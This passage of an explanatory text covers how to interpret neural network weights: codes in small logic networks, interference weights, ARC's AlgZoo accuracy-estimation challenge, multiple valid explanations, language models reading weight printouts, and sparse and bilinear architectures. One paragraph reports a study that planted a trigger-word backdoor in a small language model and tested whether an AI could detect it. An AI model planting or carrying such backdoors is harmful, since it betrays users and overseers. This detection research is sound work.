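A simplified version shows why the overlap does little harm. In it, each input has a weight of 1 to the supporting units in its code and −1 to the rest, and every bias is −1. With x₃ and x₁₁ on, each of the six units in their code has an activity of 1, for a total of 6. With x₃ and x₅ on, only the three shared units are active, for a total of 3. With x₃, x₅ and x₉ on, the total is 2, all from unit 6. The code depends on the negative weights as much as the positive ones. If the weights outside each code were 0 instead of −1, this last total would be 6, and the network could not distinguish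 three unrelated inputs from a complete pair.

The units with negative output weights also help. Inputs x₃ and x₄ belong to different pairs but share units 0 and 4. Both also have positive weights to unit 3, which counts against "true" and offsets the false signal from the shared units. The weights from x₃ and x₁₁ to unit 3 have opposite signs, so they largely cancel when that pair is complete.

Adler and colleagues then automated the pairing. Their program took the absolute value of every input weight and matched each input to the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own across the hidden units. Taking absolute values allows for the opposite signs in units like unit 3, so this step uses only the sizes of the weights. They tested networks of several sizes, with ten random formulas for each setting. When the training set was large enough for the network to do well on new cases,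 the program almost always recovered the whole formula.

A harder test used 128 inputs in a row and 128 hidden units. The network had to detect a run of four consecutive active inputs anywhere in the row. On average, about 13 supporting units had positive weights for all four inputs of a given run, and two runs shared about 2.4 such units. Adler and colleagues used these codes, together with the activities of the supporting units, to infer which runs were present. Across 50 trained networks, they identified the exact set of runs in 82.6% of test examples. When used only to decide whether any run was present, the codes gave false positives in 6.8% of negative examples and missed 7.7% of positive ones, compared with 0.7% and 1.7% for the network. The codes therefore contain most of the information the network uses, and they also give the positions of the runs, which the network was never required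 to report. The opposing units, which this decoder ignored, may partly explain the gap in accuracy.

A layer can fit only a limited number of codes. For formulas made of four-input ANDs, roughly half the hidden units support "true", and about half of their weights are positive, so a layer with j units and ℓ inputs has about jℓ/4 usable positive weights. Each AND needs four of these weights in every unit of its code, so k ANDs can have about jℓ/(16k) units each. With 32 inputs, 32 hidden units and 32 ANDs, that is two units per code. The trained networks reached this average, and errors began to accumulate at about this point.

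Some matches will also occur by chance. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, any four inputs will all have positive weights to one unit in 16 on average. With 16 supporting units, we therefore expect one match even for four unrelated inputs. A code of one or two units is weak evidence unless such codes turn up more often than they do in shuffled weights.

### Connections that are by-products

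When many features share a smaller number of units, the network also can't set the strength of each connection between features independently. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for connections that exist only because of this constraint. They define an interference weight as a connection that links interpretable parts of a model but is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

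Their model, built at Anthropic, is a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 4,096. Every token's direct effect on the prediction passes through a channel of 256 numbers. Multiplying the matrices on either side of this channel gives nearly 16.8 million "virtual weights", one from each token to each possible next token. But the two matrices contain only 2.1 million numbers, so most virtual weights depend on one another.

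As a result, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" supports "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, this connection is stronger than the one from "IN" to the correct ending, "E". Ranking the weights from "IN" by size would therefore put a useless connection first.

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's prediction error when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output, it is

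½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to that output. If s is always 1, a weight of 4 to an output with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0008. A weight of 1 to an output with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, about 130 times as much. The large weight barely matters because the rest of the model has already ruled that output out.

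Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness moved "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The score for "utions" was about a thousand times lower than the best. In some cases, though, large weights were helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights supported parts of Chinese characters.

They then expanded the whole model into 331 million virtual weights, using a transcoder to replace the hidden units with more interpretable features. Removing the least effective 70% of these weights raised the error on new text by only 0.01 nats, from a base of 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the error far more. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, while helpful and harmful ones were mixed together in the middle of the range.

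The resulting model was not one a person could read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. About 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, but 2.4% of all 331 million virtual weights is about 8 million, which is more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the features are the problem, and that better features would need fewer connections. Some of their transcoder features were still polysemantic.

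One of their examples shows how this affects the reading of a single unit's inputs. A feature that is active on line breaks in computer code has its largest positive weights from positions in the text. These weights are nearly irrelevant because a second path through the model almost cancels their contributions. Strong negative weights from other kinds of blank space are among the most useful. The surrounding code excites the feature at both line breaks and other blanks, and the negative weights block it at the other blanks.

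### Working with groups of units

When single units are hard to interpret, one approach these studies suggest is to sort the hidden units by their output weights before looking for patterns. Adler and colleagues trained one hidden layer on two formulas at once. Some units looked random when the inputs were arranged by the first formula, but they had clear codes for the second formula and larger weights to its output.

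The second is to compare inputs instead of units, looking for pairs of inputs whose weights have the same sign on many hidden units. This also requires a baseline. If the signs are random, two inputs have a 1.1% chance of agreeing on at least 13 of 16 hidden units. With 16 inputs there are 120 pairs, so about one pair will agree this well by chance.

If the inputs are mixtures, the mixing has to be undone first. Adler and colleagues used a fixed matrix to blend all the inputs before they entered one network. The largest raw weights of one hidden unit then pointed to the wrong inputs. Multiplying the input weights by the mixing matrix gave the unit's weights from the original inputs, and the codes reappeared.

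Another approach is to cluster units with similar weights and describe each cluster's average activity. If there are no clusters, as in Newgas's networks, a reader can still choose two inputs and sort the units by the signs of their weights on those inputs. For units with bands, a reader can similarly list the inputs that produce each combination of bands, then sort them by the network's answer as well as by the question. Sorting by both made unit 2 of the kinship network readable.

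A reading of a group of units also needs to be tested on the whole group. Removing the six units that carry x₃ and x₁₁ would also remove three of the five units for x₅ and x₁₂ and two of the four for x₉ and x₁₃, so it is better to set only the weights from x₃ and x₁₁ to those six units to zero. If the code is right, the network should then miss most cases in which x₃ and x₁₁ are the only complete pair, but still recognise the other seven pairs.

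## How much of a small network these readings explain

A reader can correctly identify what several hidden units do and still not know why the network is as accurate as it is. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks that are test cases for this problem. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32.

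The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 3, 9, 5, 7, the answer is the fourth position. They are recurrent, which means that they read the numbers one at a time and use the same weights at every step:

hₜ₊₁ = relu(W·hₜ + u·xₜ)

Here xₜ is the new number, hₜ lists the activities of the hidden units after the previous step, u holds the weights from the new number to the hidden units, and W holds the weights between hidden units. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the hidden activities into one output per position, and the answer is the position with the largest output. With d hidden units and n numbers, the network has d + d² + nd weights and no biases.

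### Explanation as an estimate of accuracy

ARC thinks an explanation of a trained network should yield an estimate of how well the network performs, calculated from its weights rather than from examples. For a network that chooses between ten positions, "10% accurate" is such an estimate, but a very poor one. ARC therefore compares each estimate with random sampling. If a network is about 95% accurate, running it on 100 random sequences measures its accuracy to within roughly 2 percentage points, and running it on 10,000 measures it to within 0.2. An estimate from the weights should come at least as close for the same amount of computation.

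A stricter test, which ARC calls surprise accounting, counts in bits every check the explanation relies on that could have turned out differently. For example, checking the sign of a weight adds one bit. The total also includes any surprise that remains in the network's actual accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the weights.

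### Ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC analyses has two hidden units and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to identify the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand, which shows how the design works. Its first unit has a weight of 1 from the number being read, −1 from itself and 1 from the other unit. The second unit differs only in its weight from the number being read, which is −1.

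After the network reads the first number, x₀, the units' activities are relu(x₀) and relu(−x₀). At the next step, the first unit's net input is x₁ − relu(x₀) + relu(−x₀), which equals x₁ − x₀, and the second unit's is x₀ − x₁. The first unit is therefore on when the second number is larger, and the second unit when the first number is larger. Each unit, when on, raises the score for the position of the smaller number and lowers the score for the other position.

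Once its units are rescaled, the trained network has weights with the same signs but less tidy sizes. The difference between its two outputs is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the input plane. In four of these regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, where a₀ and a₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

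The remaining mismatch tilts the network's boundary slightly away from the correct line. The tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions, so the network gives wrong answers for inputs within a total angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π. ARC draws the numbers from a normal distribution, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely, so the error rate should be about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have required tens of thousands of sequences.

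The surprise comes to about 40 bits: 14 for signs and rough sizes, 4 for the comparisons in the four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that many bits, and is fairly comfortable claiming full understanding. But checking every region is practical only in a tiny network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

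### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four hidden units, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries between parts of the network. Its estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure than in the first case. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is 99.99% accurate.

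### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

The third network has 16 hidden units, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. ARC looked for units in it with few strong connections and found five. The table lists their approximate weights after rescaling. All their other incoming weights are close to zero.

| Unit | From new number | From unit 2 | From unit 4 | From unit 6 | From unit 7 | Activity |
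|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | The largest number before the newest |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | How far the newest number exceeds all earlier ones |
| 7 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | How far the newest number falls below the largest so far |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The same as unit 7, ignoring the number one step before the newest |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | The same as unit 7, ignoring the number two steps before the newest |

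(If every number considered is negative, the "largest" counts as 0.)

If the sequence begins 2, 5, 3, 4, units 2, 4, 6 and 7 are at 5, 0, 0 and 2 before the 4 arrives. When it arrives, unit 7's net input is 5 + 0 − 4 = 1, which is how far 4 is below the largest number so far. Unit 1's net input is 5 + 0 + 0 − 2 − 4 = −1, so it turns off. Unit 1 doesn't respond to the 5, and no other number exceeds 4. The difference between the two units shows that the largest number came two steps before the newest.

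Unit 2 receives the numbers in the sequence through unit 4. Its direct weight from the sequence is near zero, so a reader who looked only at that weight could easily conclude that the numbers don't affect it. Because unit 4 also depends on unit 2, a reader has to work out the two together.

ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network that computes the largest number with each of the ten positions left out in turn. It uses 22 hidden units and is 99% accurate. The trained network has only 16, and ARC has not matched most of them to units in its design. Most of the 11 units outside the table have many substantial connections. The five readings also treat weights as exactly 0, 1 or −1, and the resulting errors grow as units build on one another. ARC therefore has no good estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights, and would regard one that matched sampling as a major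 research breakthrough.

ARC has posed this as an open challenge. One estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests testing a method on many copies of the network, each with enough noise added to its weights to change the accuracy.

### What others have added

Several readers responded to the challenge in comments on ARC's post. One approximated the input that units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden layer as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This explained 99.2% of the variation overall, but only about 95% for some subsets. The commenter could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this behaviour, and had not examined most of the other units.

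Another commenter found that almost every ablation greatly reduced accuracy, so the densely connected units are not redundant. Setting all the inputs except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%, which suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Later comments describe the hidden activities as following a spiral over time, with the angle encoding position and a smaller correction that depends on whether the largest or second-largest number came first. Another participant replied by asking for an estimate of accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed. The commenter then showed how to collapse all the steps after the two largest numbers have arrived into a single linear calculation for each pair of positions. This is progress towards the estimate but does not yet provide it.

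*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) has since outperformed sampling on a different kind of network, one with random weights, by calculating how each layer's weights transform the distribution of its inputs. Because the networks are untrained, the method doesn't have to account for any structure learned in training. The comparison also measures efficiency by counting arithmetic operations, but in practice a small share of those operations took up most of the running time.

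### Whether the standard is too strict

ARC's standard is stricter than necessary for someone who only wants to know what unit 4 responds to. The description "how far the newest number exceeds all earlier ones" is clear, and a reader can check it by running the network, whether or not anyone can derive the 95.3%. An explanation can also meet the standard without providing the kind of understanding most readers want. ARC's analysis of the ten-parameter network is largely a list of regions and comparisons, and ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability".

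If the reading of unit 4 is right, the unit should be on after the tenth number only when that number is positive and the largest of the ten. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, and the largest is positive unless all ten are negative, so the probability is 1/10 × (1 − 1/1,024), or 9.99%. If the unit is actually on clearly more or less often than this, that would show that the small weights left out of the table matter.

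The standard is reasonable for a claim about the whole network. Five good readings out of 16 do not explain 5/16 of its accuracy, because the network's outputs depend on how all the units combine. ARC's hand-built network can't supply the rest of the explanation, because it is more accurate than the trained network and so can't explain the trained network's mistakes.

### More than one explanation can fit

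Even a complete explanation may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks trained on Boolean functions (functions whose inputs and outputs are all true or false). The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation of a given kind. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly.

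The researchers first went through the network's circuits, meaning parts that still connect inputs to outputs, and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates. They counted an interpretation as consistent if applying the gates to the interpreted inputs always gave the same result as interpreting the units' real activities. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in all.

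The hand-built XOR network from an earlier section shows how such alternatives arise. Its output unit receives a weight of 1 from an OR unit and −1 from an AND unit, with a bias of −0.5. One can describe the output as "the OR unit and not the AND unit" or as "exactly one of the two hidden units". Both are right for every input, because the AND unit is never on without the OR unit. But only the first description fits the weights, because if the AND unit alone were on, the output's net input would be −1.5 and the output would be off.

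Other alternatives differ less than they seem to. If we treat the AND unit's "off" state as true, the unit detects "not both" and the output's gate changes to match. Under the paper's definition, this is a new interpretation, although it describes the same behaviour. Some of the 535.8 interpretations may therefore be restatements of each other.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the hidden units, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. This test can rule out the reading "exactly one of the two hidden units" in the hand-built network. But when they tried two different algorithms on the trained XOR network, both passed perfectly, each in several places.

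XOR has only four input patterns on which a wrong explanation could fail, so the counts can't be carried over to larger tasks. But the varied explanations do answer the same question, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour to be explained and the criteria for success. They defined two explanations as incompatible if they gave different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different units.

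One possible response is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. Another is to demand stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence at once. For someone reading input weights, the problem is narrower than the counts suggest. They know which set of inputs turns a unit on, and are unsure only how to name that set and which units to treat as responsible for the network's behaviour.

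### Language models as readers

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model made by OpenAI, could identify what a small network does from a printout of its weights. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra, without tools or a list of candidates, named the video game that each of four networks had learned to play.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute, described in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so they were not just guessing likely games. The control matters because weaker models do guess; Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks.

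These networks receive a 10 × 10 board, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt explains this layout. An input that is never on during training keeps its small starting weights, so large input weights mark where each kind of object appeared. Goworek and colleagues plotted the size of the weights leaving each input as a heatmap, and a person could easily see the paddle in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man.

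To separate this layout from the rules of play, the researchers trained networks on three other games, so Astra could not have seen the weights before. It recovered the layout every time. In Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits moles that pop up from nine holes, it found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs. For an earlier network that used only six holes, it found exactly those six.

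Astra mostly missed the rules. It described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, but the player has to choose the "do nothing" action to hit it. For a game about an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, it never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and it called the game Frogger all three times. It did better in one of three runs on a shooting game, where it inferred that the "up" and "down" actions fire shots. Those actions have strong weights even though the player never leaves the middle row.

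Ahmed's tests on image classifiers show a similar gap between finding structure and naming it. Claude kept CIFAR-10's class names after he had reordered the outputs. Another of his networks recognised types of land in satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly linked a feature for dark green to output 4, counting from zero, but named that output "frog" when it was "trees". Ahmed also found that Claude examined the first and last layers closely but sampled the middle ones. In one case, it argued from 10 of 78 hidden units that a network looked for heads and ears at the top of the image. Across all 78, the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows.

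Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, ran the test closest to the networks discussed here. They trained tanh networks to predict deaths among simulated stroke patients and planted one extra effect in the data, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value exceeds 6. The laboratory values had no medical meaning, so Astra could not infer the planted effect from general knowledge. Astra had to write a simpler formula for the network, and succeeded if the formula contained the planted effect with the right sign and at least half its strength.

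| Weights in network | No tools | Calculator and weights | Calculator and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Liu and Yang also reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and flipped the signs of half of them, which changes the printed weights but not the function a tanh network computes. Astra found the same relationships at nearly the same strengths, so it was interpreting that function rather than recognising a familiar list of weights.

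Without tools, Astra could not complete the arithmetic it had planned for the larger networks. It worked out the effects of small changes around one typical patient and applied them to everyone, which works poorly for a curved function. With a calculator that ran code, the size of the network no longer mattered. Access to the weights made no difference either, since Astra did as well when it could only choose inputs and see the predictions. ARC's baseline of running the network was just as hard to beat here.

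Larger models are even harder to interpret. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Astra picked out the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training. When they came only at the end, it was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could easily be luck. It never identified the trigger word.

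The most complete readings came from a Breakout-playing network whose weights Astra had written directly, without training. Goworek and colleagues asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate run of Astra, to turn the network back into a program. They let the models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Both models found that two hidden units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. By ARC's standard, even these readings are incomplete, because the network's average score of 502.9 was measured by playing 1,000 games, not derived.

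The written network was easy to read because it has few connections. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses 6 of the 32 units in its first hidden layer. In a trained network for the same game, nearly every weight is in use.

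## Training networks whose connections are easier to read

An analyst who controls training can make a network's connections easier to read. One way is to train the network to use few connections, so that each unit has fewer weights to interpret. Hinton's weight decay was a step towards this, but it leaves small weights in place. Another way is to choose hidden units whose arithmetic is simple enough to write out in full.

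### Three ways to shorten the list

An L1 penalty adds α times the sum of the absolute weights to the training error. Suppose the error for each weight is ½(w − w*)², where w* is the value that training would reach without a penalty. A squared penalty of ½αw² then divides every weight by 1 + α. An L1 penalty moves every weight towards zero by α and stops there, so small weights disappear. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) works through this difference for linear regression. With α = 0.5, four weights change as follows:

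| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Squared penalty | 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | −0.2 |
| L1 penalty | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the two largest | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps. *On sparse regression, Lp-regularization, and automated model discovery* (2023) describes this as a bias that moves the solution away from the lowest prediction error. One remedy is to keep the zero weights at zero and retrain the others without the penalty.

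An L1 penalty can also remove a strong connection because its input is rare. In linear regression, the penalty shrinks a weight toward zero by α divided by the variance of its input. With α = 0.02, a weight shrinks by 0.08 if its input is on half the time, but by 2.02 if its input is on in 1% of cases. A weight of 2 on the rare input would become zero, even if that input determines the answer whenever it is on.

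The number of weights that remain nonzero depends on α, so the analyst usually has to find a suitable value by trial and error. In *Sparse Deep Learning Models with the ℓ1 Regularization*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) give algorithms that adjust the penalty to reach a chosen number of nonzero weights.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, found that L1 regularization alone left a small network reasonably sparse, but with more connections than it needed. They placed the units on a plane, penalized longer connections more, and swapped units to shorten the connections. Accuracy stayed at 100% on modular addition and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits. But on three formula-fitting tasks, the error rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11.

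One of their networks learned to combine two reorderings of four objects. Each of the 24 possible reorderings has its own input, and only nine of the units fed by these inputs stayed active. One of the nine has positive weights from the reorderings that take an even number of swaps and negative weights from the others, so a ranked list of its input weights is enough to label it.

Pruning after training removes connections from a finished network, usually those with the smallest weights, including small weights that matter together. In the earlier example, ten identical inputs have weights of 0.4 each and an unrelated input has a weight of 1. Keeping only the two largest weights loses nine tenths of the ten inputs' joint effect. Training under a limit of two weights could instead put their combined weight of 4 on one of the ten. The choice among them would be arbitrary, so a missing connection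 would not show that an input is irrelevant.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned a large image classifier and then trained it further to recover accuracy. Accuracy was within a few points of the original after 70% of the weights were removed, but about twenty points lower after 90% were removed. Zhang then looked for the smallest set of internal activities that could reproduce the network's decisions about one class while every other activity was held at its average. In the original network, this set, called a circuit, contained 15.0% of the activities. In the main pruned versions, the share was 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points higher. Their circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

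### Language models with few connections

The third method limits the number of nonzero weights during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues used it at OpenAI to train small language models on Python code. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also let only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the model be nonzero.

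According to a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, this method is appealing because it guarantees few interactions and no interference weights, the by-product connections described earlier.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a target while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activity. At the same error, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model (one without forced zeros) of similar overall ability. Removing a circuit from the otherwise intact model severely damaged performance on its task.

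Forcing more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the models worse at predicting code. Making the models wider improved this trade-off. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

### A circuit with nine connections

The circuit for closing strings has just nine connections. In the first layer, one hidden unit responds to opening double quotation marks and another to opening single ones. Both units feed two channels, which are numbers that later layers can use. Both raise the first channel, so it is positive after either kind of mark. The double-mark unit raises the second channel and the single-mark unit lowers it, so it is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one.

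When the string has to end, a later layer uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the second channel's value. A positive value supports a double closing mark, and a negative value supports a single one. The second channel is the easiest part to read, because its two incoming connections amount to "double minus single".

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute that average. The researchers tested this prediction, and the complete model did fail to close nested lists correctly once they became long enough.

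Searching for a circuit can also produce a misleading one. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori trained similar models and again found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on a third. But he then searched for a circuit that would follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", a rule the model had no reason to learn. He found one with over 95% accuracy that used only about 30 activities, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". Some units also had different roles in the circuit and in the complete model. Drori used zero as the replacement value instead of the average. He attributes the misleading results to the search method rather than to sparse training.

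### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used an automated procedure to test weights in the complete model, which avoids the search for a circuit.

1. Set one weight to zero and find where in a body of text the model's predictions change most.
2. Ask a language model for up to 100 short programs that describe those places.
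3. For each program, restore the weight only where the description holds and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Restore it only where the description does not hold, and measure the repair again.

Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.0010. If restoring the weight only where its description holds leaves the error 0.0001 too high, this repairs 90% of the increase. If restoring it only where the description doesn't hold leaves the error 0.0009 too high, this repairs 10%. The description's score is the smaller of the first fraction and one minus the second. Both are 0.9 here, so the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half the text.

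| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights and don't match the 12% to 31% range given in the paper's abstract. The pass rate varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

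Weights with larger effects on error were easier to describe. About a quarter of those that changed the sparse models' error by at least 0.0001 passed reliably. The dense models had very few weights with effects that large. When an effect is below 0.000001, measurement noise obscures it, and a description can score well by chance. This test puts dense models at a disadvantage because their computation is spread over more weights, but the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects.

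One hidden unit in the Python model responds mostly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, which is lost if the unit is described only as "detects digits". In the sparse story model, a unit that responds to speech verbs such as "whispered" has 86 nonzero input weights. Among the 20 that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined, some excite the unit for speech verbs and others suppress it for "thought" and "believed". Several of these descriptions did not pass the test, and even those that pass describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

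### What carries over to a small classifier

All these results come from language models, so the percentages can't be transferred to a kinship or logic network. The analyst can still use the training method, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest weights in each layer after every update. The extra computation is trivial for a network this small.

The test of single weights is exact when the analyst can run every input. In the four-input example unit, which computes "A or B, and not C", removing C's weight changes the unit's output for six of the 16 patterns, those in which C and at least one of A and B are on. In a one-hot group, Colin's weight can matter only when Colin is the person in the question, so the analyst only has to find which of those questions the network gets wrong without it.

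But a limit on the number of nonzero weights can rule out a feature that needs many of them. In Hinton's network, a unit that separates the English from the Italians needs at least 12 nonzero weights, even if its bias accounts for the other nationality. If the analyst kept only 48 of the 144 person weights, this feature alone would use a quarter of them, and training might produce a different code. In the modular-addition example with p = 13, all of the unit's weights are nonzero, so removing any would distort the wave they form.

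### Hidden units that multiply

A bilinear layer has no activation function. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them:

h = (w·x)(v·x)

Multiplying this out gives one term wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ for every pair of inputs, so the weights determine exactly how each pair affects the unit. With two binary inputs and w = v = (1, −1), the unit computes (A − B)² = A + B − 2AB. Each input that is on adds 1, and having both on subtracts 2, so the unit computes XOR, which took two hidden units in the earlier hand-built network.

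Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) apply this to whole layers in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. For each output, they combine the hidden units' products into a single table with a weight for every pair of inputs. An eigendecomposition of the table then expresses the output as a sum of terms λ(u·x)². Each u is a list of input weights that a reader can rank, and λ gives the strength and direction of the term's effect. The XOR unit has a single term, with u proportional to (1, −1). Because u·x is squared, reversing every sign in u changes nothing, so a positive weight alone doesn't show which way an input pushes the output.

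Pearce and colleagues found readable structure of this kind in image classifiers and language models, and used the weights to construct inputs that fool a network. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so 36 inputs already form 630 pairs. The table also describes only one layer at a time, because two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs.

Modular addition suits these units well. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) writes out a bilinear network for it, in which each hidden unit multiplies one weighted sum of the inputs for a by another for b. With one-hot inputs, the score for answer c is

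w₁c·u₁a·v₁b + w₂c·u₂a·v₂b + …

where each term is one hidden unit's output weight for c times its input weights for a and b. A reader can put these scores in a p × p table for each answer and check that the highest are where a + b leaves the remainder c. A Fourier transform of the table then gives its frequencies directly, without the extra waves that a ReLU creates.

### Comparing bilinear and ordinary layers

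*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) compares bilinear layers with other kinds of layer on modular arithmetic and on tasks that require many steps. An informal write-up from the same year uses the same arithmetic tasks and measures. It reports numerical results for three networks, all of which learned to add and multiply modulo 97 almost perfectly. One of them, SwiGLU, uses a gated unit that is common in current language models.

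| Measure | Bilinear | SwiGLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier entropy for addition (true table: 4.57) | 4.33 | 2.87 | 0.37 |
| Steps around a 400-node circle without error | about 80 | about 50 | 1 |

Fourier entropy is high when a table's strength is spread equally over many frequencies. The write-up treats the bilinear network's high value as a sign that it learned the true structure. But a network can add correctly with a few frequencies, and that solution is arguably simpler to describe. The measure can also change without any change in the network's behaviour. Adding 1 to every output unit's net input leaves the softmax output the same, but it lowers the entropy of a perfect table of zeros and ones from 4.57 to 0.10 unless the analyst first removes the constant.

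For multiplication, about 25 singular vectors captured 90% of the bilinear network's table, and the ReLU network needed many more. For any non-zero answer, the true table has 96 equally strong directions, because each non-zero a has exactly one matching b. The formal paper nevertheless calls the true table relatively low-rank, which would favour the bilinear network. The informal comparison gave each number a code of only 32 values, which limits the bilinear table to 32 directions whatever the network learns.

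The circle task trains a network to name the next node, then applies its table of probabilities repeatedly. Small probabilities on wrong nodes accumulate, and the ReLU network's accuracy fell to 59% by the third step. Accuracy over several steps therefore depends partly on how confident the network is in each step. Multiplying all the output weights and biases by a large number would sharpen the probabilities without changing any single-step answer, so every network that gets single steps right would stay accurate for longer.

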